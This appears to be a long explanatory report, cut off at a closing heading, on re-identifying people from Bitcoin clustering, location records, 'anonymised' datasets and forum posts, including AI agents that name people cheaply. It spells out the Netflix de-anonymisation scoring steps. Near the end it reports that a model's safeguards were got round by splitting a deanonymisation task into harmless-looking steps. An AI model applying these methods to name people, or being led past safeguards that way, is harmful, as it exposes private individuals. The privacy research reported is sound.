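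These percentages are about services, so 94.85 per cent is not the share of customers Chainalysis could name. Naming a customer takes a further step, such as a request to an exchange, and the study didn't test how often that works. Nor did it show how well the tool would cluster an ordinary person's wallet, which attracts much less attention from analysts than a drug market. Three services are a small sample, and coverage of them changed over time. Adding a second company's tool mainly confirmed how hard it is to generalise.

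Even the lowest coverage, 24.54 per cent, protects repeat customers less than it seems to. Suppose a tool recognises that share of a marketplace's addresses, scattered at random, and a customer pays a different address each time. The chance that the tool has seen the customer deal with the market is about one in four after one purchase and, if the customer's own addresses are in one cluster, about 94 per cent after ten. Real coverage isn't random, since Lubbertsen and colleagues found that certain key addresses matter much more than others, but repeated purchases clearly make detection more likely.

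The very low rate of false positives and the precision of 0.36 that Müller and colleagues found come from different kinds of tests. Müller and colleagues tested the bare co-spending rule on legal businesses, while Lubbertsen and colleagues tested a commercial product on criminal ones, which the company has strong reasons to study closely. The risk of wrongly connecting a person to a service therefore probably depends a great deal on who built the cluster and how carefully they checked it.

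### Fresh addresses and mixing

Nakamoto advised users to protect their privacy by using a new address for each transaction. Wallets made this easy, and it stops an observer from simply looking up everything an address has ever received. But a user who receives ten small payments at ten addresses must combine them to buy something large, and an observer can then use the co-spending rule to link all ten. Users can avoid some of this by making several small payments instead of one large one, but few did, according to Harrigan and Fretter. Some services made little effort even to use new addresses. Möser and Narayanan found 5.77 million transactions in which the gambling site SatoshiDice sent its change to just 50 addresses.

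The defence can work if it is planned for. Coinbase, one of the largest exchanges, avoided creating a single cluster that revealed all its dealings with its customers, so it was missing from many published maps of Bitcoin payments.

Mixing is a more deliberate defence. In a CoinJoin transaction, several people combine their inputs and each takes out a fresh output, so the co-spending rule wrongly treats them as one person. This can ruin a cluster, but analysts can often recognise CoinJoin transactions by their shape and leave them out. Goldfeder and colleagues also showed that two purchases can undo the protection. If a tracker can find two payments by the same customer on the blockchain, it can trace each one back through the mixing to a set of wallets that might have funded it. Often the customer's wallet is the only one in both sets.

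A centralised mixer is a business that takes a customer's coins and later pays out different ones to a new address. *Unmixing the Mix* (Tippe and Deckers, 2025) reports fees of 0.5 to 5 per cent. Better mixers vary the delay and split the amounts so that deposits and withdrawals don't match. Customers depend on the mixer to keep no records, or to keep them safe. After Dutch police shut down BestMixer in 2019, data on more than 15,000 of its transactions reached researchers.

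Mixing can still work. Tippe and Deckers acknowledge that tracing methods reach their limits when someone mixes properly. In a Delft thesis with an adviser from the Dutch fiscal police, de Haan (2025) describes investigators facing more possible outputs than they can examine. He tries only to narrow down the candidates and doesn't claim to prove which output belongs to whom. But mixing tends to benefit people who know what they are doing and are careful with every payment, including those they made before they had any reason to worry.

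### Clustering in court

American courts first encountered clustering mainly in applications for search warrants, which require only probable cause. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* describes a February 2024 decision that let a jury hear it as expert evidence. Under the Daubert test, named after a Supreme Court case, a judge must be satisfied that an expert's method is reliable, and may ask whether anyone has tested it and how often it is wrong.

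Prosecutors accused the defendant, Roman Sterlingov, who was arrested in 2021, of running Bitcoin Fog, a centralised mixer. Their experts relied partly on Reactor, Chainalysis's clustering software. Atlas21, a Bitcoin news site, reports that Chainalysis's head of investigations testified to being "unaware" of scientific evidence about Reactor's accuracy. The Rage's *US Recommends 30-Year Prison Sentence For Alleged Bitcoin Fog Operator* reports that Laurent Salat, who develops a rival open-source tool and worked for the defence, found odd results in the Bitcoin Fog cluster. The judge admitted the evidence, and the jury convicted Sterlingov on all counts. He was sentenced to twelve and a half years.

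The defence also wanted to see how the software worked, but the court denied it Reactor's source code and limited Sterlingov's personal access to the details of the clustering. The judge reasoned that each disclosure raises the stakes in a "cat-and-mouse game" between those who trace bitcoin and those who hide it, in a passage reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. That may be true, but withholding this information makes it harder for a defendant to find an error in the cluster.

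In late September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Sterlingov's conviction. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer sufficiently reliable. *Суд в США оставил в силе приговор Роману Стерлингову по делу Bitcoin* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, reports that they rejected all eleven of his grounds of appeal, including his objections to the expert testimony and to the refusal to disclose the source code.

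Allowing a jury to hear a kind of evidence doesn't establish how often that evidence is right. The trial court had no study like *Ghost Clusters*, which appeared more than a year after the verdict. The low rate of false positives reported in that study gives the decision some support, though the study didn't cover Bitcoin Fog. Even a correct cluster shows only which addresses a mixer used, so the prosecution still had to prove who ran it. J.W. Verret, a forensic accountant who testified for the defence, argued that no financial evidence showed that Sterlingov did. Müller and colleagues want judges and prosecutors to consider how unevenly the co-spending rule performs before they use it to support suspicion, seize coins or present evidence at trial.

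### The same rules applied to agents

A deployer could give an agent a new identifier for every session, just as a Bitcoin wallet generates a new address for every payment.

| Bitcoin | AI agents |
|---|---|
| A new address for each payment | A new agent identifier for each session or service |
| Two addresses used as inputs in one transaction | Two identifiers that use the same payment method, access key or parent agent |
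| Change that goes to a new address | A task that passes to a new session or sub-agent |
| An exchange that has checked the customer's passport | An airline, bank or deployer that has the user's name |

Suppose agent-9f27 buys the ticket to Oslo, and a week later agent-2b60, working for the same user, orders a prescription from an online pharmacy. The two identifiers are unrelated, but if the payment firm gives both sellers the same card token, tok-3381, anyone who obtains both sellers' records can link the purchases. The airline's record contains the passenger's name, so the prescription can be tied to that name. Rotating identifiers every minute would not prevent this. Using a different card token for each seller would help, much as not combining coins helps a Bitcoin user.

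*Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes KeyLinker, a method that groups Bitcoin addresses that share a public key but look unrelated because their formats differ. A service could just as easily group agents that sign in with the same access key. Whether this exposes anyone depends on who shares the key. If a user's five agents share it, the key links everything they do. If a deployer uses one key for ten thousand customers, the customers are somewhat hidden among one another, and a service that assumed they were all one person would repeat the Mt. Gox mistake. Shared keys that make it hard to tell which agent misbehaved can therefore also protect users, at least from outsiders.

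The parent and sub-agent links that Chan and colleagues propose leave the least room for doubt, because an observer who can read them doesn't have to guess how agents are connected. Bitcoin analysts have to guess which output of a transaction is the change, and much of the work since 2013 has gone into improving those guesses.

The entire Bitcoin blockchain is public, so anyone can apply a rule invented in 2021 to a payment from 2011. Agent logs, by contrast, need not be public, and every company except the deployer holds only its own part of them. To cluster a user's agents, a stranger would first have to buy, steal or demand records from the deployer or from several of the other companies. If the deployer deletes its logs after thirty days, methods invented later can't be applied to them.

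Anyone who does have an agent's logs, however, may find it much easier to identify the user than a Bitcoin analyst would. A Bitcoin transaction contains little beyond addresses, amounts and a time. An instruction in an agent's log, such as a request to be in Oslo by 11 for an interview, might identify the user to a colleague without any clustering.

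## How many places and times does it take to single out one person?

Most facts about a person identify them less readily than an interview in Oslo, but a few ordinary facts together can identify someone just as well. Researchers have studied this mostly with location records, which may contain only a pseudonym, places and times. They measure uniqueness, the share of people in a dataset who are the only match for a given number of known facts about them. If four facts are enough to single out 90 of every 100 people, uniqueness at four facts is 90 per cent.

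### The arithmetic

Suppose somebody knows four facts about one person in a dataset of 10 million, such as that the person was at a certain railway station between 8 and 9 on Tuesday. Suppose also that each fact is true of 1 person in 100, and that the facts are independent, meaning that people who fit one are no more likely than anyone else to fit the next. The first fact then fits about 100,000 other people. About 1,000 of them also fit the second, 10 also fit the third, and on average only 0.1 fit all four.

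If each of k independent facts is true of a share p of N people, an average of about N × p^k strangers will share all k facts with a given person. The chance that no stranger does is roughly e^(−N × p^k), where e is about 2.718. If the average is 0.1, this chance is about 0.90, so about 90 per cent of people are unique.

| Facts known | Matching strangers among 10 million | Unique | Matching strangers among 60 million | Unique |
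|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | Almost nobody | 600,000 | Almost nobody |
| 2 | 1,000 | Almost nobody | 6,000 | Almost nobody |
| 3 | 10 | Almost nobody | 60 | Almost nobody |
| 4 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.006 | 99.4% |

Protection disappears abruptly between the third fact and the fifth. A crowd six times as large doesn't make up for one more fact, because it multiplies the number of matching strangers by six, while the fact rules out 99% of them.

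Real habits aren't independent, though. Suppose 1 person in 100 is at a large office park at 11 on Monday, and 80 per cent of those people are there at 11 on any other working day. Someone who knows that a person was there at 11 every day from Monday to Thursday has four facts, but about 51,000 other people still match, because the last three facts add little. Dependence can also make people easier to single out. Someone who sleeps in a fishing village and works in a laboratory 200 kilometres away may be the only person who does both, even if thousands do one or the other.

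Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, built a statistical model of phone users and removed one realistic feature at a time to see which habits affect uniqueness. When they picked each person's places at random from the whole country, or spread activity evenly over the week, the model overestimated uniqueness. People crowd into the same places at the same hours, which makes each person slightly harder to single out. Shuffling which of a person's times went with which places barely changed uniqueness.

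### What the phone records show

In the best-known study, published in 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined the phone records of 1.5 million people. Four points, each a place and a time picked at random from a person's record, were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people. An outsider might get such points from geotagged posts, or by seeing someone make a call. Making the places and times less precise reduced the risk only slowly.

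The amount of blurring needed to hide someone depends on what the attacker knows. Golle and Partridge's *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* considers an attacker who knows roughly where someone in the US lives and works. If the attacker knows both places to the census block, which is often a single city block, the median worker shares that pair with nobody. With census tracts, which are neighbourhoods of a few thousand people, the median worker is one of 21 people with the same pair, and with counties, one of 34,980. An attacker who knows only the two counties therefore can't identify most workers, although people who live and work in different regions are easier to find.

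These findings leave open whether a whole country would be a big enough crowd to hide one person. In a small sample, a person's double (someone whose records match at the same points) is usually missing, so almost everyone looks unique even if few people are. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam argued in 2015 that a country would be big enough. Using a study of credit card records, he estimated that four points would single out only about 1 per cent of people in a dataset of around 20 million, assuming that everyone who isn't unique has exactly one double.

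Farzanehfar and colleagues could test this because they had three months of records for a million people. In a random sample of 200,000 of them, two points singled out 86 per cent. Another person with the same two points would be missing from such a sample 80 per cent of the time, so El Emam's method gives an estimate of only 30 per cent unique in the full million (0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.86). The real figure was about 70 per cent. They also proved that the method always gives the lowest estimate the sample allows.

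With four points, 98 per cent of the million people were unique. For 60 million people, Farzanehfar and colleagues had to rely on their model, which estimated that 93 per cent would be unique. They also calculated a lower bound by extending the decline measured at a million people in a straight line. The true curve must lie above this line because uniqueness falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows. At 60 million, the lower bound is 22 per cent for four points and 87 per cent for five.

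The 93 per cent is therefore an estimate with a wide range. Varying the model's assumptions about how often people use their phones and how they divide their time between places gave results for four points and 20 million people that averaged 88 per cent but went as low as 43. Both the model and the lower bound also treat people's movements as independent of one another, which isn't true of couples or of parents with small children. But even 22 per cent would be far too high for a dataset described as anonymous. The United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data, for example, accepts a re-identification risk of 5 per cent.

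Uniqueness also varies by place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015) found that in Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of phone users, and that further points never raised the figure much above 80. Shenzhen had far fewer frequent callers than the United States, which the paper suggests is one reason its users were less exposed, since people who leave few records are harder to single out.

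*How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2025) examines a dataset covering 100,000 people in Japan. Its publishers had tried to protect them by hiding the city and the dates. Mishra and colleagues recognised Nagoya from the pattern of crowded and empty areas. They matched the days when people didn't commute with public holidays, and worked out that the records began on 15 September 2019. The quietest day was the one on which Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan.

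With the real map and calendar, one random point singled out 13 per cent of people and two points singled out 97 per cent. Home and workplace singled out only 68 per cent, probably because neighbours often work in the same district, while two random points are likely to include somewhere less usual. Adding the place each person visited most after home and workplace raised the figure to 91 per cent.

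Mishra and colleagues also tried adding random errors of around a kilometre to every point. Nagoya was still recognisable, and the errors partly averaged out over repeated visits to the same home. Stronger distortion protected people better but made the data useless for studying how people move around a city.

### From unique to named

Mishra and colleagues named nobody, and neither did the other uniqueness studies. These studies measure how exposed people are to somebody who already knows them. An ex-partner who remembers four evenings out can find the right record in a file without names and read the rest of it. A stranger who has only the file can't tell whose record it is, even if the record is unique. The stranger has to match it against a second source that contains names, which is called a linkage attack. Even specialists confuse uniqueness with identification. *Mobile Network Data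 for Public Health*, a 2015 review, describes the 95 per cent from the 2013 study as the accuracy with which one can identify users.

*Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (Krumm, 2007) was an early test of whether a stranger could identify people from records of where they had been. John Krumm of Microsoft Research lent GPS receivers to colleagues and their families, and collected at least two weeks of driving data from each of 172 people. He replaced their names with pseudonyms, used a computer to estimate where each person lived, and looked up the locations in a free online telephone directory. His best method placed half of the homes within about 60 metres of their true location, but he correctly named at most 9 people, about 5 per cent.

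Most of the failures came from the directory and the maps. When Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses, the directory listed the right name for only 33 per cent of them, so even perfect tracking couldn't have named more drivers than that. He also pointed out that an attacker with 172 guesses, 9 of them right, may have no way of knowing which 9.

Even so, Krumm could find some drivers' home addresses until he deleted every point within two kilometres of the home or rounded every location to a grid of five-kilometre squares. The deletions might not bother someone studying traffic on main roads, but the rounded locations would be useless to them.

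*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, June 2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents that searched the public web. The study recruited 43 people in Switzerland, who agreed to the attempt and gave their home and work addresses. The researchers then generated three weeks of artificial phone locations around each person's addresses, with errors and gaps like those in a real commercial dataset, and added invented leisure stops as a distraction. The agents received only these locations.

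Thees and colleagues first searched the web themselves and judged that 25 of the 43 people could be named from public sources. The agents named 19 people and got 18 right, a precision of 95 per cent. Their recall was 72 per cent among the 25 and 42 per cent among all 43. Each unsupervised attempt cost an average of 2.24 dollars and took 17 minutes. All 43 attempts cost about 96 dollars, or a little over 5 dollars per correct name.

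Thees and colleagues compare their 72 per cent with Krumm's 5 per cent, but this overstates the agents' advantage because the 72 per cent leaves out people who couldn't be named at all. Krumm's matching figure, which counts only the 57 or so drivers the directory listed correctly, is about 16 per cent. The figures for everyone in each study are 42 per cent and 5 per cent. These differences are still large, but the studies used different kinds of data from different countries, and people spent the nearly two decades between them putting information about themselves online.

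For 14 of the 16 people the researchers had judged impossible to identify, the agents named neither a person nor a household. This may matter more than the number of names they gave, because an attacker who can trust the names doesn't have to check them all by hand, which Krumm's attacker would have had to do.

It is hard to say how far these rates would hold elsewhere. Only 19 people were named, so the result is compatible with a true precision as low as about 74 per cent. The 43 participants were whoever the researchers could recruit, and many of them were easy to find online. A company website listed 33 by name, and a public residential register listed 19. People in the register were easier to name. The agents also used a Swiss government register of buildings, and some countries have no equivalent. The artificial traces always centred on the right home and workplace, while real traces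 are often messier. But real traces also include the person's actual leisure stops, such as a sports club that publishes its members' names, which could make people easier to identify. Thees and colleagues ran each case once and did not test how well a person or a simpler program would have done. Their study shows that some people can be named cheaply and accurately, but not how many of the millions in a commercial dataset could be.

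### Location data for sale

Such datasets are easy to obtain. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to advertising companies, and some of these records reach data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. The brokers' files contain no names, but each location comes with an advertising ID, a code that Google or Apple assigns to the phone. This pseudonym links the phone's locations into a record of its owner's movements. Thees and colleagues mention one file, obtained by journalists, with more than 50 billion locations from 12 million American phones.

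*Targeting the EU*, a November 2025 investigation by the German news site netzpolitik.org and media partners in several countries, examined free samples that data brokers hand out to attract customers. The samples contained about 278 million phone locations in Belgium. The journalists found 264 devices in the European Commission's headquarters and 756 in the European Parliament. They worked out the private addresses of five people who work or have worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions. Two of the five confirmed the data was correct.

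The journalists identified only five people from hundreds of devices, but they used simple methods and free samples. At the price Thees and colleagues paid, running agents on all 264 devices from the Commission would cost about 590 dollars, although the agents might do worse in Brussels than in Switzerland. The samples also covered some people much better than others. A digital rights activist who gave the journalists her advertising ID appeared only once, while a Belgian newspaper journalist appeared often enough to reveal his home and where he had been on holiday. The number of devices may be too high, because brokers sometimes add fake IDs to make their files look bigger.

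Location data can harm people even when it doesn't name them. Raphael Satter of Reuters reported in May 2026 that military officials had received reports of people using commercial location data to target American forces in war zones (*US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*). Techdirt's *Enemies Are Exploiting Unregulated Data Broker Location Data* (2026) quotes US Central Command telling Senator Ron Wyden of "multiple threat reports" about adversaries using the data to target or watch its personnel. These are warnings, not confirmed attacks. Someone planning a missile strike needs to know where and when soldiers gather, and has little use for their names. By September, according to The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices* (2026), the military had disabled advertising trackers on a range of its phones and computers.

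Advertisers may not need names either, if they can reach the right phone. The Star's *Your phone knows you’re at the doctor, and data brokers do, too* (2026) describes people complaining on social media that brokers combine their phones' locations with other data, infer their illnesses, and sell the results to companies offering unproven treatments.

### A service and a time

Any record of which of many things a person did, and when, can single people out as location data does, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on geography. Farzanehfar and colleagues list studies that have measured uniqueness in credit card purchases, public transport cards and app downloads. They expect uniqueness to fall just as slowly as the dataset grows in other data that hold many details about each person.

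An agent's activity log is a record of this kind. Suppose a deployer has 10 million users, and in any given hour 1 in 1,000 of them has an agent order from a certain supermarket. If the orders were independent, someone who knew three hours in which one user's agent ordered there would expect an average of 0.01 other users to match all three. The orders probably aren't independent, since a person who orders groceries on Sunday evening is likely to do it again the next Sunday. An order from a specialist shop for left-handed violins would do more to identify someone than several weeks of grocery orders.

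Habits also change, so an old list of someone's favourite services gradually becomes a worse guide to their current record. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* followed 3.5 million people in 33 countries for a year and treated the set of apps each person used in a month as a fingerprint. These fingerprints drifted slowly as people took up new apps and dropped old ones. But someone who knows that a user booked a flight at 08:14 on 12 November can still look for that booking in the log years later.

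Fewer people know such facts about an agent than about a person. Passers-by can see a commuter at a station but not an agent's call to a pharmacy. The services that agents call can see those calls, though. Suppose an airline takes 100,000 bookings a day, a little more than one a second. If a deployer's log leaked with exact times, the airline could look up the booking it received at 08:14:07 and find one or two passengers. The route would probably show which one was the user, and that single point would then be enough to name "user-58301" throughout the log.

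Rounding the log's times to the hour would hide that booking among about 4,000 others, but only until the same user booked again, because very few passengers would fit both hours. Using a new label for each session would protect the user more, because a match would then usually identify them in only one session.

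## How well have anonymised datasets and pseudonymous accounts held up?

An airline can recognise its own bookings in a leaked log, but a stranger has to find the user's name elsewhere. Researchers and journalists have done this for decades with similar records, namely datasets published without names and pseudonymous online accounts. They still disagree about how often such attacks would work on ordinary people.

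### Three early attacks

In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency that insured state employees gave researchers hospital data on about 135,000 patients after deleting names and addresses. William Weld, the state's governor, assured the public that this protected the patients. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, set out to find Weld's record. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) retells how she did it. For 20 dollars Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived. It gave each voter's name and address, along with their postcode, sex and date of birth, which were also in the hospital data. Six people in Cambridge shared Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postcode. Sweeney looked up that combination in the hospital data and sent the governor his diagnoses and prescriptions.

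Sweeney later estimated that date of birth, sex and postcode were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans, though Philippe Golle's re-estimate put the figure at 63 per cent. The method doesn't require demographic details. Sweeney told Health Data Management, for *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, that it works with any unique combination that appears in both a nameless dataset and a named one.

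In 2006 AOL put the searches of more than 650,000 users on a public website. It had replaced each user's name with a lasting pseudonym but left the searches unchanged. *New York Times* reporters identified one woman from her searches and confirmed it with her. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) reports that her searches included the name of her town and her own name. AOL's chief technology officer left the company over the release. Of the three early cases, this one is closest to an agent's activity log, because the records were text that users had typed, linked by a lasting pseudonym.

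Netflix, which then rented out DVDs, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers in the same year, for a contest to improve its recommendations. It replaced names with numbers and told anyone who asked that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves reliably. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that they could. Their attacker knows a few films that someone has watched, with a rough idea of the rating and date, and looks for that person's record as follows:

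1. Take one subscriber's record and find the films in it that the attacker knows about.
2. Give each of these films points for closeness, e^(−r/1.5) + e^(−d/30), where r is the difference between the two ratings in stars and d is the difference between the two dates in days. A perfect match earns 2 points.
3. Multiply the points by 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated the film, so that obscure films count for more.
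4. Add up the results to get the record's score, and do the same for every other record.
5. Subtract the second-highest score from the highest and divide by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the answer is below 1.5, conclude that the person isn't in the dataset. Otherwise, pick the record with the highest score.

A vague memory of an obscure film can help an attacker more than an exact memory of a popular one. Suppose 100,000 subscribers rated a blockbuster and 100 rated an obscure documentary. With natural logarithms, the films' weights are about 0.087 and 0.217. If the attacker knows the blockbuster's rating and date exactly, the right record's score rises by 0.17. If the attacker is off by one star and two weeks on the documentary, the score still rises by 0.25.

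The method singled out 99 per cent of subscribers from eight film ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings were enough to single out 68 per cent if the dates were accurate to within three days. Without any dates, the method singled out 84 per cent from eight ratings, six of them correct, if the films were outside the 500 most popular.

Step 5 matters because Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the target might not be in the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the step by deleting the target's record and running the search again, and the method usually reported correctly that there was no match.

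They compared the dataset with public ratings on the film website IMDb to attach names to its records. They used only a few dozen IMDb users, because the site's terms restricted automated copying, and found two strong matches. The best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the second-best in one case and 15 in the other. One of these people's private ratings suggested political and religious views that the public ratings didn't show. Nobody confirmed either match, and the sample was too small to show how many Netflix subscribers an attacker could name.

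### The case against alarm

El Emam and colleagues searched the research literature up to October 2010 and found 14 cases in which somebody had actually re-identified people, rather than just calculating that they could. The attackers re-identified about 26 per cent of the records on average, but the studies were so small and varied that the true average could be anywhere from 5 to 48 per cent.

But in 12 of the 14, nobody had prepared the data to a recognised standard. The best-known standard, Safe Harbor, comes from American health-privacy rules that took effect in 2003. It requires the removal of 18 kinds of detail, including every date more precise than a year and all but the first three digits of the postcode. The Massachusetts hospital data, the AOL searches and the Netflix ratings would all have failed it. Sweeney later estimated that only 4 Americans in 10,000 are unique by year of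 birth, sex and three-digit postcode.

Only one of the 14 attacks tested health data that met the standard. The US health department had a team of statisticians try to name the patients behind about 15,000 hospital records, using an expensive commercial database in place of a voter list. The hospitals checked the answers, and two were right. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to say whether proper de-identification works, but that the data in the well-known failures had not been properly de-identified. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) added in a published *Correction* that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company, and that all four of them did consulting work in the field.

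Barth-Jones challenges the Weld case. The voter list covered 54,805 of Cambridge's roughly 99,400 residents, so another man with Weld's birthday might have lived in the same postcode without being registered to vote. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 there. The chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)^173, or about 62 per cent, so the identification was not certain.

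This calculation seems to overstate Weld's privacy, because the voter list had already ruled out the other registered men. If about 35 per cent of the men in the original pool were unregistered, as in the city as a whole, only about 60 other possible matches remained, and the chance rises to about 85 per cent.

Barth-Jones also points out that Sweeney hardly needed the voter list. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, in front of television cameras, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests, the diagnosis of flu and the discharge the next day. Anyone could have found the record from those facts. Few patients get such coverage, so Weld was much easier to find than a random patient. But a colleague or ex-partner often knows when someone was in hospital and why.

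The sceptics' most general objection, which also applies to location data, is that a person who is unique in a sample may have a match outside it. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye illustrate this objection before answering it in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019). In their example, an insurer publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds exactly one that fits an employee, a man in Berkeley, born on 2 January 1968, with breast cancer. The insurer replies that the record could belong to one of the 99,000 customers it left out.

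### How likely is a match to be right?

Rocher and colleagues answer by calculating how likely it is that such a person exists. If an average of m other people in the whole population share all the known characteristics, the chance that nobody does is about e^(−m), as with the location records. But a match can be right even when the person isn't unique. If one other person fits, a guess has a one in two chance of being right, and if two others fit, one in three. Averaged over the possible numbers of other people who fit, the chance of a correct match is (1 − e^(−m))/m.

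Rocher and colleagues put Weld's chance of being unique at 58 per cent, so m is about 0.545. The chance that Sweeney had the right record from the demographics alone was therefore 0.42/0.545, or 77 per cent. If the hospital data had also given his number of children (five), the chance would have been 99.8 per cent.

It is hard to estimate m from a small sample, because almost nobody in it shares all of a person's characteristics. Rocher and colleagues trained a statistical model to learn how common each characteristic is and how strongly each pair is associated. They tested it on 210 populations taken from censuses and surveys, where they could check its estimates. Even when trained on only 1 per cent of a population, the model was wrong in about 7 per cent of the cases where it put the probability that someone was unique at 95 per cent or more. An insurer that publishes a small sample therefore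 can't rely on uncertainty about the missing records to protect the people in it. The model estimated that 15 demographic characteristics would make 99.98 per cent of people in Massachusetts unique.

This settles the objection about samples, but an attacker still needs a source that lists the 15 characteristics beside a name. Voter lists don't, but data brokers hold much richer files. Experian sold one with 248 characteristics for each household, covering 120 million Americans. Rocher and colleagues didn't test how many people an attacker could name with such a file.

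The sceptics seem to be right that a stranger with a cheap list can do little with data stripped to the Safe Harbor standard. The same method may not protect agents' logs, because Safe Harbor removes exact dates and places, and an investigator needs to know what an agent did and when. A deployer could reduce the log to years and regions before publishing it for research, but not before giving it to someone who has to trace a fraudulent payment.

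Attackers have also kept succeeding since the 2011 review. Rocher and colleagues mention that in 2016 journalists recognised politicians in the supposedly anonymous browsing histories of 3 million Germans. They also cite an Australian release of medical records for 10 per cent of the population, which researchers re-identified six weeks later. *Risks to Patient Privacy* describes the re-identification of patients in the statewide hospital data of Maine and Vermont, and notes that most states follow some version of Safe Harbor. *Re-Identification Attacks*, a later review by Henriksen-Bulmer and Jeary that began with 10,873 database entries, found a rising number of successful attacks. Most of the known attackers are researchers or journalists trying to show that re-identification is possible. Criminals may rarely attempt it, or they may not publish their attacks.

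Restricting access to records is a defence that doesn't depend on removing detail. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text data for health research?* reports that researchers haven't described any way to re-identify patients when the data stays in a secure system that admits only approved analysts and stops them from bringing in other datasets. This supports controlling who can see the records, whether or not they are labelled anonymised.

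### From a small test to a large crowd

Most identification methods are tested on a few hundred or a few thousand people, and they succeed less often as the population grows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a formula for how fast success falls, with two parameters estimated from a small test. One is entropy, the average amount of information the known facts give about a person. The other, tail complexity, describes how unevenly that information is spread, since some people have very distinctive characteristics and others very common ones.

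Rocher and colleagues' formula predicts that a method that correctly identifies 99 per cent of people in a crowd of 100, and 80 per cent in a crowd of 1,000, would identify about 21 per cent in a crowd of 10,000. They checked the formula against 476 sets of results. Its predictions for a crowd ten times larger than the one tested were typically off by about 5 percentage points for matching on fixed facts such as demographics, and about 10 points for machine-learning methods such as face recognition.

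By a popular rule of thumb, 33 bits of information are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because 2^33 is more than the world's population, but this assumes that the information is evenly spread. With 40 bits, the formula predicts a success rate of 45 to 99 per cent across the world's population, depending on tail complexity. It also predicts that one face-recognition system would identify 62 per cent of people from a single photograph if it searched everyone's faces. Recognising authors by their writing style, by contrast, works well among a few dozen people but fails quickly once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates.

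### What language models changed

For a long time, the difficulty of linking posts to a real person protected people who wrote under pseudonyms. The Netflix method needs two tables with the same columns, and forum posts are free text. An investigator could read someone's posts, notice a job, a city and a hobby, and search for a person who fitted, but this took hours for each account.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links, usernames and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person.

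It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 90 per cent, and its recall (the share of all targets it named correctly) was 67 per cent. Each attempt cost 1 to 4 dollars, or roughly 1.50 to 6 dollars per correct name. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was 25 to 52 per cent and precision was 72 to 90 per cent.

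A second experiment worked in the opposite direction, as an employer or stalker might, starting with 987 named LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model first turned each user's posts into a short biography. A program then converted every biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and picked the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. A cheap model chose the most likely match from these, or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave a confidence score. The attacker could raise or lower the score required to accept a match.

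| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix method, adapted to jobs, cities, schools and skills | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings, then models that compare the candidates | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The rise from 0.1 to 45.1 per cent somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the old one was never meant for CVs. A fairer comparison used film discussions on Reddit. Lermen and colleagues split each user's comments between a general film forum and several specialised ones, then tried to match the halves using only the films mentioned and the opinions about them. At 99 per cent precision, recall was 0 with the old method and 2.8 per cent with the new one. As with Netflix, the number of known facts mattered most. At 90 per cent precision, the new method's recall was 3.1 per cent for users who had mentioned just one film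 in both places and 48.1 per cent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

The researchers also split Reddit users' comments by date, with a one-year gap, to imitate someone who abandons an account and opens another. The method matched about a third of the users to their earlier comments from among 10,000 candidates, at 99 per cent precision. A new pseudonym protects much less if the person keeps writing about the same things.

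The remaining test involved people who had been promised some anonymity. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. Li had earlier named 6 of the 24 scientists tried, by splitting the task into steps that each looked harmless so that the model's safeguards didn't stop it. Lermen and colleagues didn't split the task this way, and tried the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. Their agent proposed 11 names, and they judged 9 correct after comparing the interviews with the scientists' public profiles. They can't be certain about those 9 because nobody confirmed them.

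### Were the test accounts too easy?

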